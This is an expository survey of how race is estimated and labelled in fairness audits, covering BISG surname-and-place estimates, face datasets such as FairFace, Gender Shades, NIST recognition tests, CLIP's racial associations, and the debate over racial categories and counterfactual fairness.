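where D is the lender's decision, Z is the information used to estimate race (here the neighbourhood), and the covariance measures how strongly membership of group a goes with approval among people who share the same Z. In the last row the covariance for the majority is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.1 points in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by 0.5, the majority's share of all applicants, gives an estimate 4.2 points too low for the majority. The minority's is 4.2 points too high, so the gap shrinks from 30 to about 22. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off, and that fractions tended to understate it.

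### Ally Financial

Ally Financial, a large US car lender, bought loans from car dealers and let them add a markup to the interest rate it had set. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid markups 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher, on average, than White borrowers had. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the allegations.

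Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the officials estimated it with BISG. Critics of the case often cite evidence that BISG exaggerates disparities. Most of that evidence concerns assigning each person a single race label, but according to the settlement order, officials put the probabilities directly into their models. The evidence about labels therefore does not show that their estimate of the gap was too high, though it could still have been wrong in either direction.

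The government also used the same probabilities to help decide who qualified for payments, which was harder to defend. Auto Finance News reported Elliott's objection that he had designed BISG to study large groups, not to guess the race of individuals. He said it can estimate the difference in diabetes rates between Black and White people well, but whether a particular person is Black is "an inherently harder question". In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on dealer markups.

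### Attempts to improve the estimates

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place are independent. This assumption often fails because the groups are so broad. About 42% of Americans named Lee are Asian, 36% are White and 16% are Black. Suppose a Lee lives in a neighbourhood of 4,000 people, with 2,400 White residents and 1,200 Asian residents, all of Indian origin. BISG gives this Lee about an 86% chance of being Asian, because it assumes that Asian people named Lee are as likely to live there as other Asian people. But hardly any Indian families are named Lee, so this Lee is probably White.

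*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Philip Greengard and Andrew Gelman, who replaced the assumption with counts of surnames by place from state voter files. Some states ask voters for their race when they register, so statisticians can also check estimates against these files. In a test on North Carolina voters, a newer way of estimating racial gaps cut the error in the measured differences in party registration by up to 84% compared with standard methods. But voter files leave out unregistered people, and only a few states, mostly in the South, ask for race.

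Other versions add first names, and software trained on voter files can guess race from the spelling of a name. People can now also ask a general language model, which is convenient for rare surnames because the Census Bureau's list leaves out roughly one American in ten. But a census-based estimate is easy to reproduce, and the CFPB published both its code and its data. A language model's guess can change with the wording of the request or the version of the model, and it doesn't come from a published table. An auditor who uses one should first test it on people who have reported their own race, separately for each group.

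Estimating race with a language model causes a further problem when the audited system is also a language model that reads applicants' names. If both models associate the same names with Black people, the audited system may treat applicants with those names worse, and the auditor's model will label them Black while leaving Black applicants with other names out of the group. The measured gap may be accurate for people whose names sound Black but larger than the gap for all applicants who identify as Black.

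Reference data can remain poor even when tools improve. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models: The Available Data Do Not Meet Analytical Requirements* (2021) compared BISG with commercial demographic data for about half of all Americans with credit records, to see whether either could serve as a standard of truth.

### Whether to estimate race at all

The main argument for estimating race is that outsiders could not otherwise have checked Ally's markups for discrimination. If a lender may not ask for race and no one else can test its lending, it could discriminate for years without anyone finding out. Surnames made the same kind of check possible in *Hernandez v. Texas*, the 1954 jury case. Errors about race are also more tolerable in an estimate for 100,000 borrowers than in a decision about one, if the analyst reports a range.

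Objections to estimating race concern consent and misuse as well as accuracy. Someone who leaves the race question blank, perhaps for good reason, may get an estimated race anyway. The calculation that finds borrowers who paid too much could also help an advertiser exclude them. Walter Plecker's 1943 list of Virginia families also relied on surnames and counties, but he assigned each family one race, while BISG gives a probability that has no legal force. That difference disappears if an institution turns the probabilities into labels and stores them beside people's names.

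Estimating race seems justified for measuring gaps between large groups, but much harder to justify for decisions about individuals. An auditor can keep the estimates out of customers' files and delete them after the test. The legal incentive to run such tests has weakened because federal credit rules stopped recognizing disparate impact in 2026.

Analysts can also use self-reported race instead of estimating it. For a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring, the Federal Reserve matched credit records to the race that people had reported to the Social Security Administration. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, for compliance testing only. Applicants who answer may differ from those who do not, but even a few thousand answers would let a lender measure BISG's errors for its own customers.

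## Race labels in face datasets and image models, 2014 to 2026

People who label race in face datasets see only a photograph of a stranger, often a small one. Researchers want these labels so they can check whether face software works equally well for everyone, which was difficult with older datasets. In 2014, Hu Han and Anil Jain estimated that the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard test of face recognition, were 83.5% White and 77.5% male. A program could therefore score very well on that test and still fail for most of the world's population.

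### How a photograph gets a race label

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) tried to fix this with FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, which they sorted into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

"FairFace" (2019) adapted the US census categories to faces. It counted Latino as a race, on the view that people could judge it from appearance, and divided Asians into three groups. It also separated Middle Eastern people from White, five years before the federal government did. It dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because very few photographs of them turned up.

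Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then judged the race of each face. Three workers saw each photograph, and if at least two chose the same group, that became its label. If all three disagreed, three new workers judged the photograph, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if the new workers also disagreed. Finally, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same photographs, and checked by hand every face on which the model and the workers differed, deciding the label themselves.

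FairFace accepted a race label if two out of three workers chose it, which is a weak standard. Three workers choosing at random from the seven groups would meet it 39% of the time, and after two rounds 63% of the photographs would have a label. Real workers certainly did better than that, but one of the three may still have chosen a different race. FairFace also discarded the faces that workers could not agree on. This removed the people who are hardest to classify, so software may look more accurate on FairFace than it would in ordinary use.

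Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their model on new photographs from Twitter, news sites and protests, which other Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. The model matched the workers' labels for 93% of White and 82% of Black faces, but only 38% of Southeast Asian and 25% of Latino faces. The Latino result gives little support to the idea that people can recognize Latinos by their faces.

The labels were still useful. A model trained to tell men from women on an older, mostly White dataset correctly classified 43% of Black women, while the same kind of model trained on FairFace correctly classified 92%. FairFace is also much larger, but a model trained on only 9,000 of its faces still did better on Black faces than one trained on the older dataset.

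### Whether the datasets agree

Several other face datasets use the labels White, Black, Asian and Indian. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether the labels mean the same thing in FairFace and three of these datasets. They trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so that each learned its labellers' habits, and gave all four classifiers the same photographs. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90% of the labels on BFW faces it had not seen, but an average of 72% in the other three datasets.

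To check whether the datasets differed only in the faces they contained, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset generally agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, although they had learned from a third as many faces. This suggests that the datasets' labellers followed different rules.

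Khan and Fu also collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured how much the four classifiers agreed on each person's race. On their scale, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
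| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The samples are tiny, and Khan and Fu chose the photographs by hand, so the exact order means little. The gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is still striking, since both would count as Black on a US form. Across the four datasets, the classifiers agreed more about faces labelled Black than about any other group. Khan and Fu suspect this is because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, mostly of West African appearance. A dataset with equal numbers of Black and White faces can therefore still include hardly any Ethiopians.

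The same label can also mean different things in different countries. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a dataset whose makers use "Black" in the Australian sense, for Aboriginal people. If an American team used it to test software for African Americans, the results would describe a different group.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known audit of face software, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research sorted faces by skin type instead of race. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. They avoided race labels because skin colour varies widely among people whom Americans call Black, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They also chose skin type because default camera settings suit lighter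 skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. They then merged the types into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), since a judgement from a photograph could easily be off by one type.

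| Share given the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of a third is very bad, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. These errors were not apparent from the three programs' overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, but the South African portraits were good, and the programs still misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker women in them.

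Dark skin alone cannot explain the errors, because Face++ was as accurate on darker men as on lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the training data may be more common among people with darker skin. Their study design cannot separate these explanations. Among the African parliamentarians, 86% had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, so the comparison by skin type was close to a comparison of Black Africans with white people.

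The audit quickly led to improvements. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs in 2018, the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker women.

### Later tests of face recognition

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software from around the world. Its 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

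Face recognition software can miss a match between two photographs of one person or falsely match two different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and underexposing dark skin makes them more common. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is training the software on too few faces from a group.

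NIST's current tests use country of birth in place of ethnicity because its files do not record ethnicity in enough detail. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that staff chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, so they left out France, Britain and the United States. This gives cleaner groups, but the tests provide little direct evidence about Black or Asian Americans.

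In one example from the leaderboard, software searching a database falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. Part of the gap arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to falsely match East Asian women. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of candidates, this difference accounts for a factor of 3.4, leaving a factor of about 60 unexplained. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST (2019) had already found that the most equitable algorithms for searching databases were also among the most accurate, so fairness need not reduce accuracy in these searches.

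*What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, stresses that the absolute rates are low. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. That hardly matters for unlocking a phone, but if police search for a Black woman among photographs of 10,000 other Black women, they would get about ten false matches, compared with about one in the same search for a white man among white men. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken matches in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

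### Skin-colour scales

Around 1900 the Austrian anthropologist Felix von Luschan made a skin-colour scale, like the one in *Gender Shades*, from 36 coloured glass tiles. An observer held them against skin that got little sun, such as the inside of the upper arm, and wrote down the number of the closest-matching tile. Observers often chose different tiles for the same person, and from the 1950s anthropologists switched to instruments that measure reflected light.

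Thomas Fitzpatrick, a Harvard dermatologist, devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. It sorted white patients into four types by how easily they burned and tanned, and dermatologists later added types V and VI for brown and black skin. The scale measures how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph does not show. Buolamwini and Gebru also concede that three of its six types can apply to people seen as White.

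Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin tone, designed a ten-shade scale that Google released in 2022. It distinguishes more shades of darker skin than the Fitzpatrick scale and, unlike that scale, is not based on how skin burns. Ratings still depend on the observer. Google researchers found in 2023 that annotators from different parts of the world used the shades in systematically different ways.

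Software can also compute skin colour from the pixels. A common measure is the individual typology angle,

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

where L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is how yellow the skin is. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as "light". If the same person stands in the shade and L falls to 56, the angle is 22°, which counts as "tan", two classes darker.

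Even with better lighting, skin brightness would be only one of the things people use to sort each other. Kärkkäinen and Joo computed this skin-colour angle for FairFace and found that it could not distinguish East Asian faces from White ones. An auditor who grouped NIST's photographs by skin colour would probably put many East Asian women with the Europeans and miss most of that 60-fold gap. A colour scale also can't measure discrimination based on a name, an accent or known ancestry. But a race label hides differences between lighter and darker people within a group, so auditors should use both measures when they can.

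### CLIP and hypodescent

Image software no longer needs a list of races in advance. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. The model converts a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, so a user can type in any labels and see which fits the picture best.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, included a test on FairFace. CLIP chose "White" for 58.3% of the faces that FairFace's workers had called White, but it matched the workers on 91.3% of the others. CLIP had seven labels to choose from, and it may have labeled some of the White faces Latino or Middle Eastern, which are hard to tell from White. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) suspected that CLIP had learned hypodescent,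 which census takers had to apply in 1930.

They used image-generating software to blend pairs of portraits of American volunteers who had stated their own race. Each series of 21 images ran in 5% steps from a Black, Asian or Latino face to a White face of the same sex. They made 1,000 series for each combination of group and sex, and recorded whether CLIP scored each image closer to, for example, "a photo of a Black person" or "a photo of a White person".

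| Share given the minority label | Women, 50% blend | Women, 25% minority | Men, 50% blend | Men, 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 69.7% | 18.6% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian and White | 89.1% | 52.7% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino and White | 75.8% | 50.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

The pattern is strong for women and weak or absent for men. The 53.8% for Black and White men is little different from an even split, since the 1,000 series reuse the same volunteers. A strict one-drop rule would put every number in the table near 100%. The psychologist Arnold Ho and colleagues found in 2011 that people apply hypodescent more strongly to men, so CLIP did not simply copy the human habit.

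Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation. CLIP's score for "White" hardly changed across a series and closely followed its score for "person" alone. English caption writers seldom mention that someone is white, so "White" may work much like "person". If it does, a minority label will score higher whenever a face has enough of the features that captions do mention. CLIP could produce this result without learning any rule about mixed ancestry. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the model reflects American racial hierarchy. The two accounts are compatible, because treating white people as the default is part of that hierarchy.

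Wolfe and colleagues tested one version of CLIP with one wording, and did not ask people to sort the same images. People may not see the midpoint of a computed blend as half White. Offering only two labels also affected the results. When they added "mixed race" as an option for blends of Black and White men, it outscored the other labels on average in the middle of the series, though its own score was higher towards the Black end than at the midpoint.

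CLIP's scores also linked race to pleasantness. The more closely CLIP matched a blend of Black and White faces to the label "Black", the more closely it matched the blend to words such as "agony" and "prison", and the less closely to words such as "love" and "peace" (correlation 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women). For blends with Asian faces, the correlation had the opposite sign.

### Image generators and tests in 2025

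Developers have used CLIP to steer image generators, and the generators can reproduce its associations. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave a CLIP-guided generator portraits of volunteers and the words "an American person". It lightened the skin of people of every race, and lightened Black people's skin by 35%.

By 2025 researchers could trace some of these associations to the training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covers a public collection of 400 million captioned images that resembles CLIP's training data. The study used software to find more than 276 million people in the images and label their apparent sex and race. Men, and people labelled Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with text about crime. How often words appeared with men or women accounted for 60% to 70% of the sex bias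 in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The software inferred race from the images, so any mistakes it makes consistently will carry over into the audit.

*Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) tested how models of this kind associate medical jobs with FairFace's faces, and its title gives two of the results. It used FairFace because the dataset has a separate Middle Eastern category and more than one Asian category. The categories Kärkkäinen and Joo chose in 2019 therefore still determine which groups can be compared in audits that use it. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) measured skin colour instead of using race labels in pictures of people with stigmatized conditions and identities. Stable Diffusion XL, the newest of the three versions it tested, produced darker and less varied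 skin than the older ones. All these tests used open models that are now several years old, and the effects may be much larger or smaller in the latest commercial systems.

### Reading character from faces

Some researchers have tried to predict conduct from faces. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained classifiers on identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom the police had identified as criminals. Their best classifier separated the two groups with almost 90% accuracy. They reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips, eyes set closer together, and a smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

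In their 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov identified the likely flaw in Wu and Zhang's study. The criminals' photographs came from the police, and the non-criminals' came from the internet. In the examples that Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seem to be smiling slightly and the criminals are not. A smile flattens the upper lip and widens the angle from the nose to the mouth, which matches two of the three differences they reported. Their classifier failed when they shuffled the labels, but this check only rules out memorization. A classifier that detected smiles or the source of the photograph would also pass it.

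The classifier would be of little use even if its accuracy were real. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of criminals and 90% of non-criminals, and one man in 100 is a criminal. Among 100,000 men, it would flag 900 criminals and 9,900 non-criminals, so more than nine in ten of the flagged men would be innocent.

Critics have compared this work to Francis Galton's composite portraits of convicts, which had the same aim, but the two methods fail in different ways. Averaging the portraits blurred away the villainous look that Galton expected. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of photographs, and it will usually find one if the sets come from different places.

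Models trained on captions can learn people's impressions of a face, which are distinct from what the person is like. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used computer-generated faces to vary one feature at a time, and found that CLIP's scores were much like human judgments. CLIP scored smiling faces higher on favourable traits and gave its most extreme scores to the faces of Black women.

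The labels that a user offers also shape the result. For a test reported in *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), OpenAI's researchers added words such as "thief", "criminal" and "gorilla" to FairFace's categories. CLIP put 14.4% of Black faces and 5.5% of White faces in the non-human categories, but it put 16.4% of Black faces and 24.9% of White faces in the crime-related ones. It put 29.5% of faces of people aged 10 to 19 in either a non-human or a crime-related category. When the researchers added the label "child", that share fell to 14.7%, while the share for people in their thirties hardly changed.

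## The dispute over reifying race in fairness research, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, fairness researchers have argued about whether they should use racial categories at all. Critics say these categories, which governments often drew up to rank people, become more fixed each time someone uses them, even in an audit meant to help. Defenders answer that nobody can find racial discrimination without sorting people by race. Some philosophers and lawyers also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a system would have decided if a person's race had been different.

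### Groups learned from segregation

Benthall and Haynes wanted to avoid both reifying race and ignoring racial inequality. They argue that segregation keeps racial categories alive, so a fairness method could look for segregation directly instead of using racial labels. The method would use the characteristics that lead people to assign someone a race: appearance, social class and ancestry.

Their method has five steps:

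1. Describe each person with a list of yes-or-no facts, such as dark skin, low income or birth abroad. Photographs might supply the facts about appearance.
2. Add up the lists for everyone in a neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that large and small neighbourhoods are comparable.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of facts on which the neighbourhoods differ most.
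4. Apply those weights to each person's own facts to get a score, and split people into groups at a cut-off.
5. Use these groups as A, the group variable, in an ordinary fairness test.

To study segregation in a social network, an analyst would add up the lists of each pair of connected people instead of each neighbourhood.

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of 500 people. In one, 80% of people have dark skin and 60% have low incomes. In the other, both figures are 20%. The gaps are 60 and 40 points, so the method gives weights of 0.83 for dark skin and 0.55 for low income. With a cut-off of 0.7, it sorts people by skin colour. A cut-off of 0.5 would also put poor light-skinned people in the same group as dark-skinned people, and the method does not determine which cut-off is right.

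Now suppose the same 1,000 people live in different places, so that one neighbourhood is 60% dark-skinned and 80% poor, and the other is 40% dark-skinned and has no poor people. The weights become 0.24 and 0.97, and the same cut-off sorts people by income. Under both housing arrangements, 300 of the 500 dark-skinned people and 100 of the 500 light-skinned people are poor. An employer considering all 1,000 hires 25% of the dark-skinned people and 50% of the light-skinned people, whatever their income.

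| Where people live | Groups the method finds | Hired | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly segregated by skin colour | Dark-skinned and light-skinned | 25% and 50% | 0.50 |
| Mainly segregated by income | Poor and not poor | 31% and 42% | 0.75 |

The employer behaves identically in both cases, but the second result hides much of the discrimination.

Benthall and Haynes never built or tested the method, and recognized that its groups might not match racial categories. They suggested checking the groups against people's racial labels, and thought a mismatch could be useful if it revealed a kind of segregation that the law ignores. But that check needs the labels the method was meant to avoid. Their suggestion that every race entry in a dataset come with a note of who made it, when and in what circumstances is easier to adopt.

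### Race as several measurements

Hanna and colleagues agreed that the field had reified race by using racial statistics without examining them, but they argued that replacing race with other groups sidesteps the problem, because people already sort each other by race. The hiring example supports this argument, since the method finds the whole gap only when its groups match the way the employer sorts people. They also doubted that groups learned from housing would suit a study of courts, schools or jobs. People would probably treat the new groups as races anyway. Many customers of genetic ancestry companies do this with their results, although geneticists warn against it.

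Their own proposal builds on Wendy Roth's point that race covers several variables. They adapted her list of measures of race and the research each one suits.

| What researchers record | How they record it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The race people feel they are | An open question | Voting, social networks |
| The box people tick | A question with fixed options | Population change, disease rates |
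| The race others see at first sight | An observer's judgement | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| The race others infer after contact | An observer's judgement after hearing an accent or a surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| The race people think others see | A question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical features | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, access to health care |

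They ask researchers to collect more than one of these measures where possible and to explain their choice. They also warn against reducing race to physical features, a practice with a long history in racial science.

The claim that these measures differ has more evidence behind it than most claims in this dispute do, and the mismatch between death certificates and surveys is part of that evidence. But the proposal is expensive, and using several measures would give a tester more results to choose from, so it is important to choose the main measure before seeing the results.

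Researchers can sometimes find a problem without a racial breakdown. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and others of 13 jurisdictions where police used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, which was reason enough to distrust its predictions.

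### How researchers used racial categories

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) reviews the field's early work. It covers all 60 full papers on both fairness and race from the 2018, 2019 and 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Abdu read each paper line by line and noted how it defined race, what reasons it gave and which values it appealed to. Because there was no second reader, agreement between readers can't be measured, but most of the counts below need little interpretation.

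Of the 60 papers, 24 mentioned race but did not sort anyone by it. Another 12 used an abstract group variable that could stand for race, sex or anything else. The remaining 24 named specific categories, using 14 different lists between them.

| Categories | Papers (some used more than one list) |
|---|---|
| Black and White | 11 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |
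| More than two races | 8 |

The eight papers with longer lists used nine different lists. Four papers switched between lists, and only one explained why. Only three of the 24 papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, another put them in "other", and the third left them out.

Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their categories. Some kept the categories that came with the data. Others merged groups because an algorithm could handle only two, or because small groups gave unreliable statistics. One paper had no race data and used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset as a stand-in for the protected attribute.

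Earlier critics had accused the field of copying its categories from American law. Abdu and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 papers described race in terms of legal protection, but none used the exact census list. They concluded that computer scientists' preference for simple, general methods had shaped the categories as much as the law had. Both can influence the same paper, as when a researcher uses the official labels in a sheriff's file but keeps only the Black and White rows to simplify the analysis.

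Abdu and colleagues complain that researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular list of racial categories. They do not think everyone should use the same list, because different questions call for different groups. But an employer that meets the four-fifths threshold with one list and misses it with another could publish only the first result, and readers who did not know about the second could not object. The study covers only three years of one conference, which has since become more self-critical, so current practice may be better.

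### Mickel's experiment

Mickel tested how vague racial categories can affect a model. A label such as "non-White" could cover Black and Hispanic people, or only Hispanic people, and readers often cannot tell which. She trained six simple models to predict reoffending, using the Broward County data that ProPublica had used to examine COMPAS. None of the models used race as an input, but the groups in their training data differed. She then tested every model on all the groups.

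| Groups in the training data | Accuracy, everyone | Wrongly flagged, Black | Wrongly flagged, White | Accuracy, Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.8% | 39.7% | 15.2% | 61.8% |
| Black, White | 67.9% | 41.0% | 15.6% | 62.7% |
| White, Hispanic, Other | 68.0% | 35.1% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| White, Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 12.3% | 62.7% |
| Black, Hispanic, Other | 67.4% | 41.3% | 16.5% | 64.7% |
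| Black, Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 16.9% | 64.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but among Black people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly predicted to reoffend ranged from 34.8% to 41.6%. It was lowest when the training data contained no Black defendants, probably because the police arrested Black defendants again more often, so models trained without them predict lower risk.

Mickel also stresses the changes for smaller groups, which are much less certain. Her percentages imply that the test included 102 Hispanic people, so the rise in accuracy for them from 61.8% to 64.7% is a difference of three people. For the 69 people recorded as "Other", the highest and lowest accuracy differ by only two people.

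The experiment shows that it matters which people are in the training data, and that a label like "non-White" does not reveal who they are. It does not show what happens when the same people get different labels, because Mickel never changed anyone's label. The best-known result also held in every version: among people who did not reoffend, Black people were 21 to 25 percentage points more likely than White people to be wrongly flagged.

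She proposes a questionnaire for people who make datasets or models. It asks, for example, who decided each person's race and whether people could choose more than one category. When she filled it in for the Broward County data, many of the answers were "unclear". She wants better documentation but would keep the categories for audits.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The tests described so far compare groups, while others concern what would have happened to one person. Under counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To work this out, researchers draw a causal diagram with arrows from race to factors such as neighbourhood, income and arrests, and from those to the decision.

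Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the causal diagrams used in fairness research misdescribe what race and sex are. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard diagram has an arrow from sex to admission and a path that runs through choice of department. Researchers who hold the department fixed can measure the "direct effect" of sex.

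This requires modularity, the assumption that one can change one arrow in a diagram without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test the assumption on religion. Their example is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in the resurrection of Christ. Under modularity, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. One Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if all Catholics did this, Catholicism would be a different religion. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen is part of water, so it makes no sense to call attending it an effect of being Catholic.

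They argue that the same is true of sex and race. On this view, segregated neighbourhoods and heavier policing are part of what it means to be Black in the United States. Comparing a Black defendant with a White defendant who has the same address and arrest record therefore removes much of what race is before measuring its effect.

They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes is irrational and unkind, but it is unlike racial discrimination, because earlobes do not affect where people live or how others treat them. If they did, earlobes would become a category that needed protection. Racial discrimination is a distinct wrong because race does affect these things, yet researchers hold them fixed to measure its direct effect. Kasirzadeh and Smart agreed in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021)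 that researchers must say what race is before they can discuss its causal effects.

The objection is conceptual, so no experiment can settle it. It also applies to fewer tests than it may seem to, because selection-rate ratios, error rates and calibration involve no claim about what would have happened if someone's race had been different. It affects these measures only when an analyst adjusts for income or neighbourhood and calls the remaining gap the effect of race.

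### Replies to the causal objection

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow had offered one answer in 2016, describing race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change separately. For example, an experimenter can send employers résumés that are identical except for the name and measure the effect of the name. That effect is narrower than the effect of race because a name is only one cue.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) defends causal diagrams that include race. It treats race as a high-level summary of more detailed features that someone could in principle change, much as temperature summarizes the motion of molecules. A researcher must state which features make up race, and can then draw arrows from race without breaking modularity. This answers the formal objection, but people who disagree about what makes up race will draw different diagrams.

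Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that he finds on both sides of the argument, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Membership in a racial category depends on real or presumed descent, he argues, so a White person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still White. Researchers can therefore define several effects of race, depending on what they hold fixed:

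all-else-equal effect = Σ [y(Black, v) − y(White, v)] · w(v)

within-race effect = Σ y(Black, v) · b(v) − Σ y(White, v) · c(v)

Here v is a neighbourhood and y is the rate at which prosecutors charge people of a given race who were arrested there. The first formula uses the same neighbourhood weights, w(v), for both races. The second uses b(v) and c(v), the shares of Black and White arrestees who were arrested in v.

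Leavitt's example is a prosecutor reading arrest files from Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and the Upper East Side, a rich and largely White part of Manhattan. The numbers here are invented.

| | Brownsville | Upper East Side |
|---|---|---|
| Black people charged | 65% | 45% |
| White people charged | 60% | 40% |
| Share of Black arrests | 80% | 20% |
| Share of White arrests | 20% | 80% |

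The all-else-equal effect is 5 points, because the gap is 5 points in each neighbourhood. The within-race effect is 17 points, because prosecutors charge 61% of Black people (0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 45) and 44% of White people (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40). The other 12 points arise because prosecutors charge people arrested in Brownsville at a higher rate. Whether those points count as racial discrimination depends on the moral and legal question of whether the place of arrest is a good reason to charge someone.

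Leavitt also allows researchers to hold some factors fixed and let others differ by race. In a study of police violence, for example, they might hold fixed whether people openly carried a weapon, which can justify force, but let dress and neighbourhood differ.

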